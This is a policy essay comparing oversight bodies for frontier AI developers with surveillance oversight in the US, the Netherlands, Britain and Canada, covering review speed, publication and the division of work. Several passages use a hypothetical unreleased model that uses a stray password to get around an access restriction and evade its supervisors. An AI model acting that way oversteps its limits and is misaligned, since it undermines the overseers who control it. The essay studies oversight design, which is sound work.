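The quickest federal action against a frontier model so far was the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 widely that same week (Associated Press, 2026). Officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Friday, June 12, the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a license. No legislator or judge had to agree first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Late that night, Anthropic announced that it had to cut off access.

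The federal review of new models takes longer, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. That limit seems to reflect bargaining more than an estimate of how long testing takes. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

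In an emergency, surveillance law lets the executive act before a court has ruled. The Attorney General can approve a wiretap but must tell a FISA judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order by then, the surveillance has to end, and the government generally cannot use what it collected. Congress set the deadline at 24 hours when it created the court in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

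The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has more time to review whole programs. It normally has 30 days to rule on the yearly Section 702 certifications, but a judge can extend the deadline. Judge Bates extended it in 2011, when his inquiry into the NSA's internet collection lasted about five months.

Congress usually legislates on a cycle of one or two years. Its intelligence committees write a bill each year to authorize the intelligence agencies' activities, but Congress passed no such act for fiscal years 2006 to 2009. Other bills have until the end of a two-year Congress to pass. Legislators can act faster when they are frightened. In 2008, President Bush signed the bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, but everyone could see the banks failing. If a committee learns in secret that an AI model has evaded its supervisors, the other members of Congress have no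 reason to hurry until the committee tells them.

PCLOB published its first full report on Section 702 in July 2014 but did not publish its second until September 2023, partly because the board lacked a quorum for some of that time.

Expert bodies can be much faster if they have access and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, within weeks of Anthropic's agreement to outside assessments. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. A public overseer would probably want more time to resolve those doubts.

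### How much changes in the meantime

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. METR's measurements allow a rough calculation of what such slowness costs. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would need, and count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. If the trend continues for *t* months, task length grows by a factor of

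**2^(t/3.6)**

The length of the tasks AI models can do doubles three and a third times a year, which is about a tenfold increase. In November 2026, the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten times that is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and a hundred times that is more than a year's work for one person.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency surveillance without a court order | 7 days | 1.05 times |
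| Federal review of a model before release to partners | up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| PCLOB's study of the phone records | about 7 months | 4 times |
| Yearly Section 702 approval or intelligence authorization bill | 1 year | 10 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 18 months | 32 times |
| One Congress | 2 years | 100 times |

The formula gives a factor of about a billion for the nine years between PCLOB's two full reports on Section 702, so the trend isn't reliable over that long a period.

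Even over shorter periods, the formula only extrapolates a trend in task length, mostly on software tasks, and does not measure danger. A developer could double the length of the tasks its model can do while making the model safer through better supervision. It could also make an existing model much more dangerous in one afternoon by giving it new permissions, and METR's estimate would not change.

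A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error would put a year's growth between about eight and 13 times. The same analysis found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

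*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious challenge, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to measure the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This matters for an overseer of internal use because the data cover the kind of work the overseer would be watching. But if task length doubled only half as fast as METR estimates, it would still triple in a year and grow tenfold during one two-year Congress.

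### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, but it also gives some idea of how long an overseer of internal use might have to act. By METR's trend, the length of tasks models can complete would grow by about a tenth in that time.

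Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so a new model could still do other work inside the company, and nobody outside has to approve what happens when it ends. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times linked the difference between the two waits to pressure from investors, who expect Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is hopelessly short. He calculates that if control is lost after six more generations of models, the waits will have given the world 84 extra days.

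A two-week wait may be too short for some overseers to find out much. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, so the state might hear about a problem only after the wait had ended. A board with PCLOB's powers would still be waiting for its subpoena. A court that followed the FISA court's rule on draft applications could decide in time if an agency already had its evidence. CAISSI's engineers could run useful tests if they had the model and its in-house tools from the first day. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, the board could get its subpoena and have a month or two left to read the logs.

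### Emergency stops

The overseers' different speeds matter less if each gets work that suits its pace. An emergency stop has to come within hours, or at most a few days. Executive agencies are best placed to order one because they have officials on duty every day and engineers who can judge a warning. Congress would first have to give one agency clear authority over internal use of AI.

The procedure for emergency surveillance is a good pattern for other urgent oversight. Suppose the dissenting members of the safety team call the agency on the day the engineer finds the stray password. By evening the agency could have ordered the developer to keep the model off the shared machines and told a judge about the order. It would then have seven days to justify the order to the judge, who would have to uphold it or it would lapse. If the agency was wrong, the company would lose a week's use of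 the model on those machines. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days, and the government never had to justify that to a judge.

A part-time board could not meet quickly enough, though it could authorize a full-time staff member to order a stop, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. A senator can call the company's chief executive within the hour, but the chief executive does not have to do what the senator asks.

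### Approving a new model for internal use

An overseer needs weeks of testing to decide whether a developer may start using a new model in-house, and perhaps two or three months if the model will do research with little supervision. A full-time board or an agency could make the decision in that time, with a judge available if the developer disputed the result. Congress should not take part, because it would rarely finish before the model was out of date.

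The overseer can save time by starting before the model is ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Evaluators who had followed the training could spend the waiting period examining the finished model instead of learning how the company's tools work.

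Overseers could approve a range of uses, since they could not approve every change to a model that changes daily. For example, they could let the model write and test code but start training runs only if a person agrees. The developer could then improve the model within those limits and would need a new decision only to go beyond them. Somebody would have to check that the developer stayed within the limits, which is another reason to keep evaluators on site.

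### Reviewing a whole program

It is reasonable to review once a year whether the rules work, whether the agency treats developers alike and whether the same sort of incident keeps happening, because these things change more slowly than the models do. The yearly budget cycle already gives committees a reason to ask, and a board can follow one subject for longer than most legislators will. Yearly approval by a court helps only if Congress has set specific requirements that judges can check the program against.

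Nine years between full reports would be far too long, and even a yearly review could come months after an important change, so Congress could also require a review after any serious incident. Congress would be wise not to write a fixed measure of capability into a statute that takes effect 18 months later. A duty to keep logs, or to tell an overseer about new permissions, would stay useful much longer.

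### When delay protects people

Slowness can be a safeguard. The Constitution makes lawmaking difficult partly so that a frightened majority cannot do too much at once, and the June order is a fair example of the mistakes a fast executive can make. Bates took five months and found constitutional problems that a judge rushing to finish in 30 days might well have missed. Developers can also use the time to improve security. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

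But deliberation protects people only if the risky activity stops in the meantime, and usually it continues. While Bates questioned the government in 2011, the NSA kept collecting under the previous year's approval. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate how much this matters. Because research continues during Anthropic's six-week delay, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The 14-day wait, if the company repeated it for each new model, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low, but the shorter wait still gains much more time because it keeps the newest model out of the research.

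Whether a model may run while the overseer decides therefore matters as much as how long the decision takes. A developer that may run the model until someone objects gains by answering questions slowly, while one that must wait for a decision has good reason to send the logs the same day. But if developers must wait, an understaffed or timid overseer could hold up harmless research for months, and companies would press Congress to weaken it. Amodei's proposal balances these risks sensibly by ending the wait automatically unless an agency extends it, though the agency should have to give written reasons for an extension that a judge can review.

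Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about particular models while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and is more hopeful about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would stay in force while overseers argued about a particular model, but Congress or an agency would have to agree on the limit beforehand.

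## How the public can hold secret overseers to account

An overseer can act in time but still act badly, and voters may never find out. Suppose a Senate committee hears in closed session about the model that used a stray password, decides the incident was trivial and drops it. The senators will all face an election eventually, but voters won't know about the incident or the decision to drop it. Senators also get no credit for excellent secret work, which may partly explain why Congress has overseen intelligence so half-heartedly between scandals.

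How much the public can learn depends on the kind of secret. The president largely controls the release of classified information, but a committee or a judge can publish a company's secrets without the president's consent. In 1998 the House Commerce Committee put about 39,000 internal tobacco industry documents online, although the companies argued the documents were legally privileged. The chairman, Thomas Bliley, had long been an ally of the industry. Most secrets about AI development belong to companies, so legislators could publish more about AI than about spying, if they were willing.

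| Overseer | What it can publish | Who decides on classified facts | Who decides on company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Reports, transcripts, speeches | The full chamber in theory, the executive in practice | The committee |
| Executive agency | Test results, rules, statistics | The president | Mostly the developer, unless a law permits release |
| Closed court | Opinions and summaries | The executive | The judge |
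| Independent board | Reports and dissents | The executive | Whoever Congress names in the law |

### The Senate's report on CIA interrogation

In March 2009 the Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after September 11. The agency would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them in a CIA building in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied, after contractors had checked each document. The staff received more than six million pages and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. The project cost about $40 million, and the committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, said the CIA had spent most of that on its special arrangements for the files.

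Using the agency's computers caused other trouble. In 2010 the CIA removed about 900 documents that it had already given the staff. The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, agreed with criticisms the agency was officially rejecting. The CIA suspected the staff of taking the drafts improperly, searched their part of the system, and asked the Justice Department to consider whether they had committed a crime. Feinstein denounced the search in a Senate speech in March 2014. The CIA's director, John Brennan, dismissed the accusation, but that July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access. Nobody was prosecuted, and a CIA review board recommended no discipline.

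The committee approved the report in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to ask the executive branch to declassify a summary. Months of argument over redactions followed, and the CIA helped decide what to redact. The summary, about 500 pages long, came out on December 9, 2014, a few weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate. It concluded that the brutal methods had not produced unique intelligence and that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. The CIA admitted serious mistakes, but it and several Republicans on the committee disputed the finding on effectiveness.

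Even a summary had some effect. In 2015 Congress restricted government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. But the full report is still secret. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act because it belongs to Congress, which the act does not cover. A committee studying a frontier developer should insist on its own copies of the logs. It should also decide early what it will publish, since the next chairman may not want to publish anything.

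### What a senator may reveal

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can start the release of classified information without the executive's permission. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee, a majority of its members can vote to release information they think the public should have. The president then has five days to object. If the president objects personally and in writing, the committee can take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to release anything over a president's objection.

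The House has a similar rule and first used it in 2018, when Republicans on its intelligence committee voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the FISA court about Carter Page. The FBI had "grave concerns" about the memo's accuracy, but President Trump did not object, and it came out within days. Trump initially refused to release the Democrats' rebuttal, which came out three weeks after the memo. The procedure is easy to use when the committee's majority and the president want the same disclosure, but the public is also most likely to hear only one side in those cases.

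A senator acting alone can disclose secrets in Congress. The Constitution says that members of Congress shall not "be questioned in any other Place" for their speeches and debates. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He put thousands of pages into the subcommittee's record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this immunity covered Gravel and his aide for the meeting, but did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher.

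Few legislators have followed Gravel's example. The Senate can punish or expel its members, and a senator who reveals secrets may lose a committee seat and the access that comes with it. The agencies might also tell the whole committee less afterward. Some restraint is sensible, since a single senator may misjudge the harm a disclosure will do.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon prefers to warn that a secret exists without revealing it. In 2011 he said Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, and two years later Snowden's documents showed what he meant. In 2026 he gave a similar warning about Section 702. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying he had asked several administrations to declassify the matter and all had refused so far.

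Reporters and other legislators learn from such warnings where to look, but they can easily misread them. Some journalists assumed that Wyden meant a FISA court ruling from March 2026, but Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that he meant a different classified opinion. Oregon voters can reward Wyden for warning them, but they still don't know what the warning was about.

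### The FBI's filter tool

The ruling that Wyden's listeners had in mind shows that many people can know about a violation that the public cannot read about. It concerns searches of messages collected under Section 702, including many from Americans who were in touch with foreign targets. Since April 2024, the law has required FBI agents who search for an American's messages to record a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The Justice Department must then audit the search.

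The FBI had a tool that avoided all this. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), an agent picked a case number or a target's account, saw a list of everyone who had communicated with the target, and chose a person from the list to read that person's messages. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The next month the court ordered the government to find out whether choosing a name only sorted results the agent already had or ran a new search. In February 2025 the department reported that choosing a name ran a new search, but it did not have the records to tell whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI turned the tool off and promised to notify the court before using it again.

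The judge approved the program for another year, noting that the FBI seemed to be improving because less than 1 percent of the searches in recent audits had broken the standard. The Justice Department's inspector general, relying on reports from the FBI and the department, also concluded that widespread improper searching appeared to have ended, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). The Brennan Center objects that nobody had counted or audited searches made with the tool, so the improvement might be smaller than it looked, though neither side can prove its case without the missing records.

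This part of the story is public because the system worked roughly as Congress intended. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) released a redacted opinion that September, two days before a 180-day legal deadline. It consulted the FBI, the NSA and the CIA about what to black out, although the opinion criticized some of their practices. ODNI said it had checked that no redaction hid a violation or spared anyone embarrassment. It published the legal reasoning and withheld facts about targets and techniques.

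On March 17, 2026, the court renewed the program again, but its opinion found fault with filtering tools at several agencies. The opinion was not public two days later, when the government issued a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which advertised a compliance rate of 98.9 percent. That figure covered searches that the FBI had identified as involving Americans and that the Justice Department had reviewed.

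After the ruling leaked in April, the Brennan Center, citing press reports, wrote that the FBI had been using another, similar tool, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. The administration described the problem more mildly in talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained for *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). It referred to capabilities that "could present deficiencies" and said officials were studying how the order would affect their work. The administration had until April 16 to appeal or fix the problem. In a speech that day, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden said the press was reporting an appeal, and asked how Congress could renew the law without knowing what needed reform.

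Wyden had some leverage because the law was about to expire. On April 30 the Senate wanted to extend it for 45 days without a recorded vote, a step any senator can block. Wyden asked for a provision requiring the government to declassify the opinion. According to The American Prospect, the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, objected. The Intercept (2026) reports that they settled on a letter from Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asking the executive branch to release the opinion within 15 days. Wyden's office printed the letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The two senators write that they "expect" the release, which is strong language from committee leaders but not a legal order.

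The administration let the date pass. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told other senators that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read at a secure office in the Capitol. He also complained that the FBI would not explain why searches in a category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. A week later he introduced a Senate bill *To amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 to improve transparency* (2026), which would have required publication within 14 days. The surveillance law lapsed on June 12. Members of both parties had blocked extensions that did not include reforms, according to ARI's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance*.

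The law required the government to release the FISA Court opinion by September 13. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the duty fell on the office of Jay Clayton, who now also leads the president's AI task force. EPIC, a privacy group, asked Clayton's office for the opinion in October, got no response and sued on November 24, when the opinion was still secret. Because the statute has lapsed, the program's only current legal basis is a document the public can't read.

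The 2025 release showed that the government can publish the legal reasoning in the opinion and black out the techniques, which may need to stay secret. An appeal might be a reason to wait, but the 180-day deadline failed because nothing happened when the government missed it. Congress could make a secret court's approval expire if the government has not published a redacted opinion in time, perhaps with one short extension from the judge. Officials who wanted the program would then have a reason to finish the redactions.

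### When an executive agency stops publishing

An executive agency can publish quickly if the president allows it. In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman did not explain the instruction to the Journal, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

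A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. That may have been a good reason to stop some reports, but it would not justify stopping all of them. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 became public only after OpenAI had fixed them, and readers still learned something useful about the product and the center.

In August the White House declined to publish the framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the executive order makes the tests and the threshold for coverage secret but does not classify the framework. An official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds that Meta,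 Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies attended a meeting to review it. The companies under review could therefore read rules that were withheld from the people they are supposed to protect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Members of both parties have written to officials. Senator Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary about undisclosed models, and in October two Democratic senators asked how much influence the industry had on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Neither letter could compel an answer. From January, committees under Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena the framework, and because it is unclassified, they could publish it without a declassification review.

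### A board that kept its own report secret

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is legally required to publish as much as it can. It did this well with its 2014 reports on surveillance, but not with its study of XKeyscore, the NSA's tool for searching intercepted emails, chats and browsing records. The board spent about five years on that study and finished a classified report around the end of 2020.

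In June 2021 Travis LeBlanc, one of the members, published an unclassified statement criticizing the report. He said his colleagues had not properly examined whether the tool was lawful or how often analysts had broken its rules, and had not tried to declassify the report. The NSA replied that it had done the necessary legal reviews. Readers couldn't tell who was right without seeing the report.

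The board was much more open in 2014, and its members' willingness to argue with the agencies probably mattered a great deal. Snowden's leaks do not explain the difference, because they had exposed XKeyscore as well as the programs in the 2014 reports. The law sets no deadline for publication and gives nobody outside the board an easy way to enforce its duty to publish.

LeBlanc's statement was still useful because it told the public that a report existed and what he thought was missing from it. Every member of an AI board should have the right to publish an unclassified dissent without the majority's permission. A company might complain that a vague dissent damages its reputation without giving it a chance to answer, but letting the company publish a reply alongside the dissent would largely solve that problem.

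### Can substitutes stand in for the public?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, calls the people who check secret government work on the public's behalf "surrogates". In her Just Security article on the government's own use of AI in national security, she includes congressional committees, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She would add less obvious ones, such as foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, which know things the federal government needs and can bargain over how it behaves. She wants surrogates to make sure officials obey the law, answer for their decisions and justify them.

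Relying on outside surrogates is attractive because a government can't publish everything, and outsiders with different goals are more likely to notice what insiders miss. Deeks admits that the usual surrogates are weak, since party politics gets in Congress's way and courts mostly defer to the executive on national security. She expects AI to make their work harder, because even the officials who use a system may not understand how it reaches its recommendations.

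The FBI case supports her argument that surrogates can find violations. Government lawyers noticed the filter tool, a judge made them investigate it, and the FBI turned it off before the public knew about it. The surrogates did less well afterward. The Justice Department had exposed the first tool but reportedly approved the second, and the inspector general depended on the agencies' own reports. The public heard about the 2026 ruling from people who spoke to reporters without permission, and oversight should not depend on such disclosures.

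Surrogates also disagree with one another. Cotton and Wyden were both elected senators on the committee that received the opinion. Wyden wanted a legal requirement to release it, and Cotton blocked one. Voters could not read the opinion, so they had little to go on except party loyalty or the senators' reputations. Surrogates can establish for the public whether an agency broke a rule, but they are much less able to settle whether the rule is a good one, because reasonable people may want different things from it.

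Deeks's list needs some changes for private AI development. Technology companies can restrain the government when it wants to use their models, as Anthropic did, but they can't represent the public when they are the ones being overseen. An agency that wants a model and a developer that wants to sell it may both prefer to stay silent. State officials in California and New York are better placed to object, because they receive reports from the same companies and don't work for the president. But those reports are also confidential, so the officials would need permission to say publicly that a federal overseer had ignored a problem.

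### What the public could see

People can judge a secret overseer without seeing its evidence if they know what it does. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She also wants it to announce promptly when it restricts a model and explain why. Export controls are a precedent. For decades the government published the strength at which encryption software needed a license but kept its assessment methods secret.

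De Mooy also proposes that a missed report trigger a warning to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures end the whole arrangement unless Congress renews it. Her proposals concern review before release. Reports on internal use would need additional figures, such as how many times developers reported that a model had evaded a restriction and how often an overseer let the work continue.

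Figures like these may reveal which company had a problem, even when they are totals, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. And a low number of restrictions could mean either that the models are safe or that the overseer is timid. Short accounts of individual decisions would tell readers more. In the stray password case, an overseer could announce that an unreleased model had used a password to get around an access restriction, that the company's own safety staff had disagreed about the risk, and that the model could continue its research on fewer machines for 60 days. A rival would learn almost nothing about how the developer trains its models, but a voter would know enough to ask a senator why the model wasn't turned off.

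## Dividing the work among several bodies

One body can test a model while another issues the decision about it. For example, an agency's engineers could find out what the model does with a password it comes across, and a judge could decide how long to keep the model off the shared machines. Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk (2016), writing about surveillance, argue that the government, parliament, judges and a specialized commission should all take part in oversight. They also want someone to check an operation before it starts, with the power to declare it unlawful.

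The argument for dividing oversight is that no single body has everything the job requires. An agency has engineers but answers to the president, while a judge is independent but has to wait for a case. Dividing the work also has drawbacks. A company may have to answer the same question four times, and four overseers who each see part of a problem may understand it less well than one who sees it all. Several democracies have divided oversight of their intelligence services this way for years.

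### What the European comparisons found

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, studied agencies that intercept communications in bulk. Its *Update of the 2007 Report on the Democratic Oversight* (2015) matched overseers to kinds of decision. Choosing the terms an agency may search for resembles issuing a warrant, so it takes a judge's skills, but it also takes knowledge of intelligence techniques and foreign policy. Even a large country has trouble finding people with all three, so the commission thought it easier to combine judges and other experts in one body.

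Judges who only authorize surveillance rarely see what it produced, because it seldom leads to a trial. Someone else therefore has to check that the agency kept to the conditions. The commission preferred to give this job to an independent expert body. It was more doubtful about parliamentarians, who lack the time and technical knowledge for continuous supervision and whom agencies suspect of leaking. But it thought a political body should discuss which threats justify collecting intelligence, what to share with foreign services, and whether the whole effort is worthwhile.

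Most European countries already use more than one kind of overseer for their intelligence services. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a 2017 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that oversight involved one or two specialized parliamentary committees in 21 of the 28 member states, judges in 17 and expert bodies in 16. Interviews suggested that expert bodies had helped the services improve their internal safeguards. The study also found that some overseers could not issue binding decisions, and that many had too little technical expertise to make full use of the services' data. By the agency's update (FRA, 2023), the number of expert bodies had risen to 18, but people whose rights the services had violated still had difficulty getting justice.

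### The Dutch panel with a technical member

In the Netherlands, a minister must approve each use of an intrusive power such as hacking by the intelligence services, and a three-member panel called TIB then reviews the approval. Two members have long experience as judges and the third is a technical expert. They ask whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, and whether a milder method would work. If they find the minister's approval unlawful, the service may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, and each extension goes back to the panel. A separate body, CTIVD, checks during and after an operation whether the services followed the rules.

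According to its annual report, TIB ruled on 4,615 requests in 2025, about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's approval. It found 206 unlawful. The services corrected nearly 70 percent of those and then got permission. The other 60 were dropped or failed again. One refusal depended on technical knowledge, because the military service had not described the technical risks of a planned hack and the panel already knew of some. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that TIB blocked a hack in its first year that would have collected information about millions of people.

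A body that gives approval in advance cannot know what will happen to the data later. CTIVD has since found that the services do not manage their bulk data as the law requires, according to *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

The boundary between the two bodies has been hard to maintain. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 covers investigations of countries with offensive hacking programs. It replaced some of TIB's advance checks with binding oversight by CTIVD during operations, and it allowed the two bodies to share their findings, which the main intelligence law does not provide for. It also let ministers appeal TIB's rulings to the country's highest administrative court. In the one case a minister appealed, the court annulled TIB's refusal because TIB had misunderstood the scope of the permission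 the minister meant to give.

TIB says the possibility of appeal has made its rulings longer and slowed some cases, a heavy burden for an office of 17 people. Both bodies now want to merge into one overseer that would follow an operation from approval to completion. A new law is expected in the summer of 2028.

### Britain's double lock

Britain requires two approvals, known as the "double lock", for the use of its most intrusive powers. A Secretary of State signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it, according to a government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The commissioners are current or former senior judges who belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO also inspects how agencies used their powers, so Britain already combines approval and inspection, as the Dutch plan to do.

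The technical experts have no vote. They sit on a Technology Advisory Panel, a small group that Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes as academics, former spies and technical specialists. But they see the agencies at work, and in 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and elsewhere. This gives them a better chance of noticing a false description than a FISA amicus who has only part of a file.

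Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight of them were among 3,036 requests to hack particular devices or networks, a refusal rate of about 0.3 percent. In 93 other cases the commissioners asked for clarification, and most of these applications were approved after the applicants explained or revised them. The Dutch rate of 4.5 percent is higher partly because TIB counts a request as unlawful even if the service later corrects it. But 1.3 percent of Dutch requests never got approval, which is still above the British rate. British applications may be better prepared, or British judges may be more reluctant to contradict a minister.

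The ministers have some power over the commissioner who reviews their decisions. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary became the first public authority to withhold documents from the commissioner, who did not get them until September 2024. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, sets IPCO's budget. The budget fell by about 4 percent for 2025–26, although applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when) had risen by almost a third since 2020. IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. Congress should not let an AI agency set the budget of the court or board that reviews its orders.

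### Canada's three bodies

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner is a retired judge who works part time. When a minister authorizes intelligence activities that might break Canadian law or invade Canadians' privacy, the commissioner decides whether the minister's reasons are reasonable, and the agency cannot start until the commissioner approves. Most authorizations last up to 12 months, according to Lux Ex Umbra's blog post *What the overseer saw* (2026).

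The commissioner received only 14 authorizations in 2025, because each can cover a whole category of activity. He approved 13 in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The partial refusal concerned a new class of otherwise illegal acts that the intelligence service CSIS wanted its staff and sources to be able to commit. The minister had not explained how those acts would stay within the limits Parliament had set. The commissioner publishes his decisions, with redactions, and follows up on earlier criticism. In 2024 he let CSIS keep a foreign dataset for one year instead of the requested five, because it had not given him information about a past violation. CSIS answered his concerns before he renewed the permission. A judge or agency could likewise give only short approvals to a developer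 that had left questions unanswered.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an expert body of up to seven members, examines afterward whether activities were lawful, reasonable and necessary. It can review any federal department, but departments do not have to follow its recommendations. The *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists nine reviews with 45 recommendations. It says that departments routinely give inconsistent answers to NSIRA's requests and sometimes resist NSIRA's right to see their files.

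NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians, studies whether the agencies are effective and whether the laws governing them make sense. Like NSIRA, it can only make recommendations, and elections interrupt its work. The two bodies coordinate to avoid duplication but sometimes choose related subjects. Both recently examined foreign interference in Canadian politics. NSIRA looked at how agencies had passed on intelligence about China, while an NSICOP special report covered interference in democratic institutions more broadly.

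Neither the commissioner nor NSIRA has a right to see Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. The commissioner says he cannot fully judge a minister's reasons without the documents the minister relied on. A second overseer does not help much if the same documents are closed to both.

| Country | Who must approve in advance | Who gives technical advice | Who reviews afterward |
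|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Minister, then TIB | A technical member of TIB, who helps decide | CTIVD |
| Britain | Minister, then a judicial commissioner | Technology Advisory Panel, which has no vote | IPCO's inspectors |
| Canada | Minister, then the Intelligence Commissioner | The commissioner's staff, with briefings from the agencies | NSIRA and NSICOP, which only recommend |

In all three countries, an elected politician takes responsibility for an operation before a judge reviews it. No elected politician approves a developer's use of its own model, so the head of an agency would have to fill that role.

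### Letting legislators into the FISA court

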